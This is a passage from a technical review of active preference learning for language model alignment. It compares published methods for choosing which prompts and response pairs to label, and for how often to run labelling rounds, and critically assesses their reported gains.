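| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Choosing high-variance prompts gave scores 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than choosing prompts at random. The standard errors were typically one to two points, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but high-variance prompts also scored higher in all four comparisons on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Choosing by variance gave scores 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than choosing prompts by their largest reward gap.

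In another experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The experiment also didn't test a random 10% for comparison, so the gain may come partly from training on less data.

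Preference variance does not measure how uncertain the reward model is. It favours prompts on which the reward model already scores some responses clearly above others, and human labels on those prompts may mostly confirm its rankings. The method is most useful for avoiding prompts whose responses are all alike.

### Keeping a batch diverse

The practical version of APO can fill a batch with nearly identical prompts because it updates its uncertainty estimates only after each batch. Melo and colleagues found the same problem with information gain, the ensemble score from the previous section. Only about 70% of the prompts in the batches it selected were distinct, and one Reddit post appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

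Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for diversity:

score = information gain + β × (log D − ψ(n + 1))

D is based on the distance from a prompt's embedding to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is larger for isolated prompts. n is the number of selected prompts within that distance. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. When BAL-PM picks a prompt, n rises for its neighbours, which lowers their scores. The first pick nearby lowers the bracketed term by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. BAL-PM can update these counts after every pick without retraining a model. Nearly all its batches contained only distinct prompts until it had used most of the posts.

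Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the Reddit comparisons, using the existing human labels. They added 320 labels per round and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model learned from these labels to predict which summary people preferred. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit summaries. It needed about 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which tested how well predictions learned from Reddit labels transfer to a different kind of text. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Selecting by information gain alone was no better than random sampling on Reddit.

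Some of the saving may come simply from avoiding repeated posts. The random baseline drew from all the comparisons, so it often picked posts it had already used. None of the baselines drew one random comparison per post, which would be a simple way to get some of the same diversity. The uncertainty term also contributed, since BAL-PM did worse without it.

Melo and colleagues measured these savings in preference prediction, not in the performance of the fine-tuned policy. Their metric was the average log-likelihood of human choices, which is higher when a correct prediction is made with 90% confidence than with 60%. In a small simulation with numbers in place of text, better predictions led to better policies. They left tests with real policies to future work.

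### How prompt selection goes wrong

A prompt can be unusual because it covers a neglected topic or because it is nonsense. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM may give nonsensical prompts high scores if their embeddings are spread out. APO could do the same if garbled text has unusual features. Reading the 50 highest-ranked prompts before sending a batch to labelers takes a few minutes and would reveal most such problems.

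Other prompts make sense but have no usable answer among the candidates. Wang, Zeng and colleagues let labellers choose "Neither response is valid" and discarded every comparison for which at least one person did so. They had already asked three to five people to label each one. A small pilot can show which kinds of prompt cause this before the team pays for the full set.

Low preference variance can also hide a serious problem. If all five responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" said the model was human, they would score equally badly and the variance would be near zero. Choosing between them would not help, but adding a demonstration or a response from another model would.

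Prompts that are individually worth labelling can still make a poor training mix. The paper's example of a high-variance prompt is "How to hack a computer?", because responses range from instructions to refusals. A selection rule that favours such prompts could fill the training data with dangerous requests, although most users never make them. Ranking prompts by entropy, a rule tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, can distort the mix similarly by favouring open-ended requests.

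A simple safeguard is to set the number of labels for each topic first, then rank prompts only within topics. If cooking questions make up 5% of expected use and the budget is 1,000 labels, labellers get the 50 highest-scoring cooking prompts, even if prompts on other topics score higher.

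## Choosing which two responses to compare

After selecting a prompt, the team has to choose which two responses to compare, and the advice on this conflicts. One rule is to compare responses that are nearly tied, because their labels are the hardest to predict. Another is to compare a good response with a much worse one, because the label will almost certainly be right.

### The two rules in numbers

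The Bradley-Terry model supports both rules. Let p be the probability that the labeler picks the better response. If the features of the two responses differ by the same amount in every pair, the information a label gives about the reward model's weights is proportional to p(1 − p). The last column of the table is (2p − 1)², the value of a label relative to a perfect one.

| Reward gap | Information, p(1 − p) | Chance that the label contradicts the true order | Worth as a guide to the order |
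|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 27% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 12% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 2% | 0.93 |

Near-ties give more information because the win rate changes fastest when the gap between the two responses is small. If the true gap is 0.5 instead of 0, the better response wins 62% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that a few hundred labels can detect. If the gap is 4.5 instead of 4, the win rate only rises from 98.2% to 98.9%. One label on a tied pair gives as much information about the weights as 14 labels on a pair with a gap of 4.

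A label on an exact tie, however, is random, and a policy that trains on it learns to prefer one of two equally good responses. The two measures, 4p(1 − p) and (2p − 1)², always add up to 1, so a pair that scores higher on one scores lower on the other by the same amount.

The case for comparing near-ties depends on the assumption about features. Suppose accuracy is the only feature and has a weight of 1, so the reward gap equals the difference in accuracy. The information a comparison gives about that weight is then p(1 − p) times the square of the gap, where p is the probability that the better response wins. It is zero for a tie, because comparing two equally accurate responses can't show how much people value accuracy. It is 0.42 at a gap of 2, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4.

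Comparing two nearly tied responses is informative only if they differ in ways that cancel out, such as a detailed answer with a small mistake and a short answer without one. Two paraphrases of the same answer are also nearly tied, but labeling them wastes feedback.

### Labelling pairs whose winner is still in doubt

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) developed a more selective version of the near-tie rule. Their goal is a reward model that orders every pair in the pool correctly. This depends only on the sign of each reward gap, so a pair needs more labels only while the confidence interval for its gap contains zero.

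Suppose the labels so far give these estimates for three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 to 2 | 1 |

Choosing the pair with the widest interval selects pair A, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair whose estimated gap is closest to zero, picks pair B, whose gap is already known to within 0.2. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks pair C, where either response could still be much better. This rule selects the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, defined as half the width of the interval minus the size of the estimated gap.

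They also worked out how to divide a whole budget between pairs. The standard method they compare with is G-optimal design, which makes the least certain prediction as precise as possible. If s is the standard error of a pair's reward gap, the two methods choose labels to minimise different quantities:

G-optimal design: the largest s of any pair

Zhao and Jun: the largest s / |reward gap| of any pair

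Dividing by the gap means a pair with a gap of 0.1 must have a standard error ten times smaller than a pair with a gap of 1. The true gaps are unknown at the start, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it collects labels, estimates the gaps, drops the pairs whose order is clear and recalculates how best to split the labels among the rest.

An example from the paper shows how many labels this can save. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs, and a label on one gives no information about the others. The gap is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last. G-optimal design spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels. The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, so it needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

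The main term in the label count of the algorithm that works in rounds is provably close to the minimum, apart from logarithmic factors. If no gap exceeds 4, it is within a factor of about 7. But the proof requires a final set of labels that does not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm ends by collecting a new label for every one it collected in the main rounds, which roughly doubles the number of labels. The greedy rule skips that step and has no such general guarantee.

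A more basic objection to the goal is that it can use many labels on a pair whose order barely matters. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to a pair with a gap of 0.1. People pick the better response in that pair only 52.5% of the time, so a policy that gets it wrong loses almost nothing. The theory also excludes exact ties, whose order no number of labels could settle.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using the existing human labels. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule produced more accurate rankings of unseen pairs than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other rules. Uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly.

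In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule scored higher than all five alternatives at three budgets, although its lead over some of them was within the margin of error.

Plain uncertainty sampling did poorly in a test with computer-generated preferences. The pool contained 60 pairs with wide gaps and 40 with narrow ones, and the narrow-gap pairs all varied in nearly the same way. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting those 40 for labelling, which yielded little information about anything else. After 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method. Zhao and Jun tested the version that works in rounds, which settled the most.

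None of these experiments trained a policy, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

The case for pairing responses with a wide gap in quality comes from experiments that did train policies. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could already write something better than either. DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, so the policy can move in the direction of that difference and produce responses better than the winner.

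An experiment with formatting shows this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it close to the original 5.9.

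The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI had built a preference dataset from 271,000 prompts, using responses from large models and about $10,000 worth of judgements from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced all the responses. For each prompt, they generated one response with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and one with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, then labelled the larger model's response the winner without having anyone judge the pair.

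| Training data for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Original data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. The same recipe also worked as well as the original preference data for another open model, OLMo 2.

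To find out how large the difference needs to be, Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score a sample of responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained policies improved as the average difference between winners and losers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger differences brought no further gain. These are averages for whole datasets, so the experiment does not show that a project should choose individual pairs by their difference in score.

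Training on two of the 21 datasets left the policy worse than it started. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues noticed that DPO was reducing the probability of both responses in these pairs. They suspect the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour, because both responses were much better than its own.

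They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that learns from two teachers, one more accurate than the other. Copying either teacher's mistakes may harm the student, but the difference between the teachers points towards the right answer on average. With enough dimensions, the teachers' mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's, so the student improves even if it was already more accurate than both. Training has to stop in time, because the student also learns the teachers' mistakes if it continues for too long.

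### Selecting from the responses of 30 models

A fixed rule based on model size ignores the content of the responses. ActiveUltraFeedback, which Melikidze and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, is designed to find a pair with a wide gap in quality for each prompt. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model estimates each response's reward, with a confidence interval, and a selection rule uses these estimates to pick two responses. A judge, Qwen3-235B, scores both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. After every batch of 64 prompts, the heads train on the labels collected so far.

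Three of the selection rules come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins and tries to find the best option. Many dueling bandit methods aim to minimise regret, the amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one. That makes sense for a chatbot that shows both responses to a customer, but a project that buys labels has no such reason to avoid bad responses.

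Suppose there are four responses, with these estimated rewards:

| Response | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| C | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Double Thompson sampling, which here draws a random value from each interval, always compares A with B. MaxMinLCB also compares A with B. It first selects the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning against any opponent, which is A, and then the opponent most likely to beat A, which is B. Infomax compares C with D, the pair with the most uncertain win probability, although neither is likely to be the best response.

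Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that favor pairs with a wide gap between their values. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the response with the highest value in one random draw and the response with the lowest value in another. Here it pairs A or B with D about three quarters of the time and with C otherwise. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap could be widest if the estimate for one response were too low and the estimate for the other too high. Here it picks A and C, whose gap could be as wide as 3.5 − (−2) = 5.5.

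They compared these five rules with four simpler ones. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule, named after an earlier dataset, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen, which follows Geng and colleagues, uses no judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and always labels the larger model's response as the preferred one.

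Each rule produced a dataset from the same roughly 60,000 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, and separately to train a new reward model. The Tülu model's average score on four benchmarks started at 0.506. The reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the best response, started at 0.290.

| Selection rule | Policy gain after DPO | Reward model gain | Average score of winners / losers |
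|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 / 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.7 / 3.8 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.9 / 1.6 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 / 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 / 2.1 |

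All three dueling-bandit rules produced worse policies than random pairing did. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, but compared them with others that were nearly as good. The four rules whose losing responses were weak did best. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

MaxMin had the largest difference between winners and losers, twice that of DeltaQwen, but produced a smaller gain. Random pairs differed by almost a full point but produced little gain, so the threshold of 0.55 that Geng and colleagues found does not apply to this pool and judge.

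AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, accounts for much of the gain. Without it, DRTS still beats random pairs, with an average gain of 0.083 over the other three benchmarks compared with 0.036. The main table also slightly overstates the gains from the new rules. When Melikidze and colleagues ran each rule with five random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both still more than twice the gain from random pairs. But the reward model gains fell to 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, which is no better than random pairs achieved in their single run.

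The gains also depend on the training method. Under IPO, random pairs gained 0.123 and DRTS gained 0.158. Under SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length and uses no reference model, the gains were 0.166 and 0.181. That difference is about as large as the variation between seeds. The policy trained with Infomax and IPO lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems. A project that has not yet chosen its training method should therefore expect less from wide gaps than the DPO results suggest.

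### When each rule applies

Much of the conflict arises because the labels serve different purposes. A reward model has to learn how much people value each quality, and it can learn this from comparisons between responses that are about equally good but have different strengths. In DPO, each label determines which way the policy moves, and when two responses are nearly tied, that direction is wrong almost half the time.

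The purpose does not explain everything, since pairs with wide gaps also trained good reward models in ActiveUltraFeedback. This may be because responses from 30 different models vary in many ways at once and, under the formula with changing features, a large difference in features can make up for a predictable result. By contrast, DeltaQwen always compares the same two models. Its reward model did much worse than one trained on random pairs, perhaps because it learned to tell the two models apart more than to recognise quality.

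Double Thompson sampling did far better in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses from a single language model. RewardBench 2 covers a much wider range of responses. The earlier result is more relevant to a project that will use its reward model to choose between good candidates.

The pool of responses matters as much as the purpose. Zhao and Jun worked with a dataset that offers one pair per prompt. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled it only about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, that corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.1, so wide gaps were probably scarce. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 435 pairs per prompt. When they restricted DRTS to part of the pool, its policy gain changed as follows:

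| Models in the pool | Policy gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |

With only strong models to choose from, looking for the widest gap helped very little. A project that samples all its responses from one policy may be in a similar position. It can widen the gaps cheaply by having a much smaller model write some of the responses. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using its own responses as winners and those of a 3-billion-parameter model as losers. The average benchmark score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. One risk, shown by the formatting experiment, is that the policy will exaggerate any consistent difference between winners and losers, including ones nobody cares about.

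With a single policy, choosing pairs for their variety and ignoring the estimated rewards can also help. Han and colleagues' method for choosing prompts can also choose pairs this way, before it has any labels. In a second test on film reviews, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the method chose one pair per prompt. The resulting policies again wrote more positive reviews than policies trained on arbitrary pairs, at the same distance from the starting model.

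A common practice is to sample two responses from the policy and compare them. In their simulations, this performed poorly when the policy strongly favoured a few responses and the rewards were close together, and it barely improved with more labels. The same likely responses were compared repeatedly, and the policy learned little about the rest. Choosing uniformly from the distinct responses worked better, and the designed comparisons worked best.

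### A gap in the rewards and a gap in the policy

Some of the confusion comes from using one name for two different gaps between responses. One is a separate reward model's estimate of how much better one response is. The other comes from the policy's implicit rewards and shows how strongly the policy already favours that response. *Less is More* (2025) found that the two gaps are only weakly correlated, so a pair can have a large gap by one measure and almost none by the other.

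Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them in a single score:

score = |reward model's gap| − |policy's implicit gap|

A pair with a reward gap of 4 and an implicit gap of 0.5 scores 3.5, because the policy has not yet learned most of the difference. If the implicit gap is already 3.8, the score is only 0.2. A pair with two small gaps also scores low, since there is little to learn. The implicit rewards are all zero before DPO starts, so Huang, Wu and colleagues used the average log probability per token instead.

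The score above ignores which response each model prefers because reward models make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. A score that kept the signs would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, among the highest in the dataset, and the policy would train on a false label. Ignoring the signs gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, so the pair is skipped. The drawback is that the score also skips pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, and the policy would learn most from correct labels on those pairs.

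In the experiments, a reward model had already labelled about 60,000 pairs, and each rule chose 40% of them for training. On AlpacaEval 2, policies trained on the highest-scoring pairs beat those trained on a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. On Arena-Hard, the margins were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by a large reward gap alone or a small implicit gap alone also beat random selection, but by less.

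This method saves training time but not necessarily labels, because it needs a good reward model before it can rank anything. It also depends on which reward model the project uses. *Less is More* found that pairs with the widest gap according to one strong reward model can be ambiguous according to another that performs about as well on a benchmark. Picking the widest of many estimated gaps makes the problem worse, since the largest estimates tend to include the largest errors. Averaging the gaps from two reward models would remove some of these errors.

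### Whether wide-gap pairs need human labels

A project has little reason to pay a person to compare two responses if it can already predict which one will win. A label on a pair with a gap of 4 gives about 0.13 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the gap is zero. Wide-gap pairs are useful for training because the responses contrast, but the project has that contrast once it generates them, before anyone labels them.

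The experiments support this. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest policy gain under DPO. Geng and colleagues tested the point more directly by having GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. Its labels matched the model-size rule on 80.5% of pairs and reversed the rest. The average benchmark score was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the original ones. With this many pairs, correcting individual labels made little difference as long as the winners were better on average.

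This only works if the larger model is better at what the project needs. Most of the benchmarks in these experiments test mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, where larger models are usually better. A larger model is not necessarily better at matching a company's house style, or at giving answers that suit people whose preferences differ from those in its training data. On a specialist subject that neither model knows well, the larger model's answers may not be usefully better. The Geng and Melikidze experiments did not use human labels for their pairs, so neither shows how well the assumed winners match human preferences.

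A small sample of human labels can check the assumption. If labellers choose the expected winner in 90% of 200 wide-gap pairs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The project can then label the remaining wide-gap pairs automatically and use human labels for pairs whose responses have different strengths and an uncertain winner. If labellers choose the expected winner only 60% of the time, they don't see a wide gap between the responses, and the project needs their labels on those pairs too.

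## Labelling in rounds and deciding when to stop

Training changes the responses a policy produces, so labels on its early responses become less informative about its current ones. A project can address this by labelling in rounds, each using responses from the latest policy. It then has to decide how often to start a new round, and when another round would cost more than it is worth.

### Why old labels lose value

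Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers are factually correct. Only 9% of random pairs then contain two correct answers, so 10,000 labels include about 900 such comparisons. After training, 90% of the answers are correct, so 81% of pairs contain two correct ones. The policy now needs to learn which correct answer is clearer or more useful, but the old labels contain little information about that.

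Old labels also leave the reward model unreliable on the policy's newer responses, which makes over-optimization more likely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of labelling with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimization generally decreased from round to round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

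Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safer, because a policy that had over-optimized early often failed to recover. But the total number of labels grew with each round, so the experiment doesn't show that four rounds of 1,000 labels beat one round of 4,000.

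Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the responses' age more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from real users. An existing reward model scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the training pair. The runs differed in how often the latest policy replaced the model writing the responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

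| Model writing the responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% |
| Starting policy throughout | 53.2% |
| Replaced every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| Replaced every 5 updates | 78.7% |
| Replaced every update | 83.1% |

Fresh responses made a large difference, but they didn't have to come from the latest policy. Ten updates covered about 320 prompts. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, replacing the model that generated the responses every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it after every update. The same interval made training unstable on the users' prompts, so the safe interval depends on the task.

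More rounds of labelling may not help with prompts that the policy never answers well, because on-policy training is limited by what the policy writes (*Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

### What each round costs

A simulated labeller answers in seconds, but people take longer. A project that updated its policy after every 64 labels would need 313 rounds to collect 20,000, which would take more than ten months at one round a day. Labellers can work on one batch while the policy trains on the previous one, which removes most of the waiting. The responses they label then come from a slightly out-of-date policy, but the results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a short lag does little harm.

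Retraining also takes more computation as labels accumulate. Suppose a project collects 16,000 labels in 16 equal rounds and retrains from scratch on all the labels so far after each round. It processes 1,000 labels the first time, 2,000 the second and so on, for a total of 136,000. If it retrains only when the number of labels has doubled (at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000), the total is 31,000. Kveton and colleagues used a similar schedule to save time. The drawback is that half of the labels come from the last round, when the same version of the policy generates every response.

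A project can avoid retraining from scratch by updating the existing models with each new batch, but such training can become unstable.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, compared these approaches in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used about 200,000 prompts. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preference data. The experiment had four arms:

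| Arm | Who writes the responses | Which two the labeller sees | When the models train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy replaced every 400 batches | Random | From scratch after every 400 batches |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | After every batch of 64 prompts |
| Online with exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 with the most uncertain winner | After every batch of 64 prompts |

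In both online arms, each batch of labels first updates the reward model, which then trains the policy. The policy learns from the labelled pairs and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt. It also trains on another 64 prompts that have no labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than their online method, which is a reason for caution in projects that plan to use DPO this way.

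Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. The team prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number ε in the signal that trains the policy:

signal for a response = P(it beats the other response) − 1/2 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. Without the nudge, A's signal is 0.2 and B's is −0.2, so training raises A's probability and lowers B's with equal force. Adding a nudge of ε = 0.05 to both changes the signals to 0.25 and −0.15. The policy still learns to prefer A, but the net push is towards responses it already writes. This may help because lowering a response's probability does not control which other responses become more likely. Asghari and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate and going back to a version from before the collapse, but both gave worse results than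 the nudge.

The exploration arm uses the infomax rule described earlier. Here, 16 responses make 120 pairs, and the rule picks the pair whose predicted win probability has the highest variance. To estimate this variance, the reward model has 100 extra heads, which add less than 5% to its parameters. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral".

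With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploration arm reached the same win rate against the starting policy as the offline arm did with 200,000.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, of which the selection rule is only one part. Comparing the exploration arm with the online arm better isolates the effect of selection, because the online arm also uses fresh responses but picks its pairs at random. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the experiment, online and periodic labelling both raised win rates, but not to the level of the exploration arm. Fresh responses and selection therefore both contributed, and a project that switched from offline to online labelling would get part of the gain without estimating uncertainty.

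Neither gap between the curves can be attributed to a single change. The online arm differs from the offline arm in its fresh responses, the nudge, and training on the best and worst of 16 responses. The exploration arm chooses pairs differently from the online arm, but its main reward head is also a small neural network instead of a single layer. Asghari and colleagues did not report an arm with that larger head and random pairs.

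The periodic arm adds little to the comparison at 20,000 labels because, at 64 labels per batch, its policy was first replaced after 25,600 labels. Until then, its labels were of the same kind as the offline arm's.

Infomax's success is surprising because it trained worse policies than random pairs did in ActiveUltraFeedback. This is probably because the policy there trained directly on the selected pairs, many of which contained two similarly poor responses. In the DeepMind experiment, the selected pairs were mainly used to improve the reward model, which could then train the policy on pairs with a wide gap in quality. All 16 candidates also came from the current policy, so there were probably fewer poor responses to waste labels on.

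The same simulated labeller gave the labels and judged the policies, so the saving may not carry over to human labellers.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. They did not measure this. They fitted the following curve to the win rates of each arm and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

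Here n is the number of labels, a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 0.5, and b controls how fast the policy keeps improving. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

The projection depends on the two arms having different values of b. The exploration arm's labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, while the equivalent number of offline labels increases 5,000-fold. This requires the exploration arm's b to be about log 5,000 / log 50 = 2.2 times the offline arm's. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. Anyone planning a budget should use the measured tenfold gain, and treat even that as optimistic until someone repeats the experiment with human labellers.

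### Asking only when the model is unsure

The DeepMind method buys one label for every prompt in a batch. A project can also skip the labeller when the model can already predict the answer. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, built this into DPO. Their method is called ADPO, like the unrelated one by Kveton and colleagues, and treats each pair as follows:

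1. Compute the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses.
2. If the gap is less than 1.5, ask the labeller.
3. If it is larger, use the policy's own preference as the label.
4. Update the policy and go to the next batch.

A gap of 1.5 means the policy gives one response an 82% chance of winning. All the gaps are zero before training, so the labeller sees every pair at first and fewer pairs as the policy becomes more confident.

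Ji and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral and used 62,000 pairs with existing labels. They describe these labels as human, but the dataset appears to be UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
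| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Asking below a gap of 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| Asking below a gap of 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Asking below a gap of 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |

The method did slightly better than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO scored almost as well when it stopped at 35,700 labels as it did with all of them, so most of the apparent saving in labels was possible without any selection. At similar numbers of labels, which is the fairer comparison, the method scored 59.01 and ordinary DPO scored 58.60. Nearly all of that difference comes from one test, TruthfulQA, and the method scored lower on school mathematics and general knowledge.

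The result depended on the policy's own labels. When Ji and colleagues left out the confident pairs instead of labelling them automatically, the average was at most 58.50, even with 43,000 labels. But automatic labels can also hurt performance. With the threshold at 1.0, the mathematics score fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4. If the policy is confident and wrong, training on its own label makes it more confident, and no labeller sees the mistake.

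A small gap can also mean either that the policy has learned too little to rank the pair or that the two responses are equally good. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) separates these cases with an ensemble of reward models. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, the prompt goes to the labeller. Otherwise, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The method drops pairs where the reward models predict that either response is about equally likely to be preferred. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, so the ensemble cannot reinforce its own mistakes.

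The labeller was another reward model. After training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 18,300 of its labels, AERO had a length-corrected win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The closest earlier method, SEA, reached the same rate using 27,300 labels. Online DPO with random pairs reached 40.5% using 38,400 labels. Each result comes from a single run.

Singhal and colleagues also tested the selection rule by itself, using a 1-billion-parameter model. They compared their method with a version that sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random. Choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared, and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. This is stronger evidence for requesting labels selectively than the comparison by Ji and colleagues, although the labeller made no random errors and also judged the win rates.

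### A rule for when to stop

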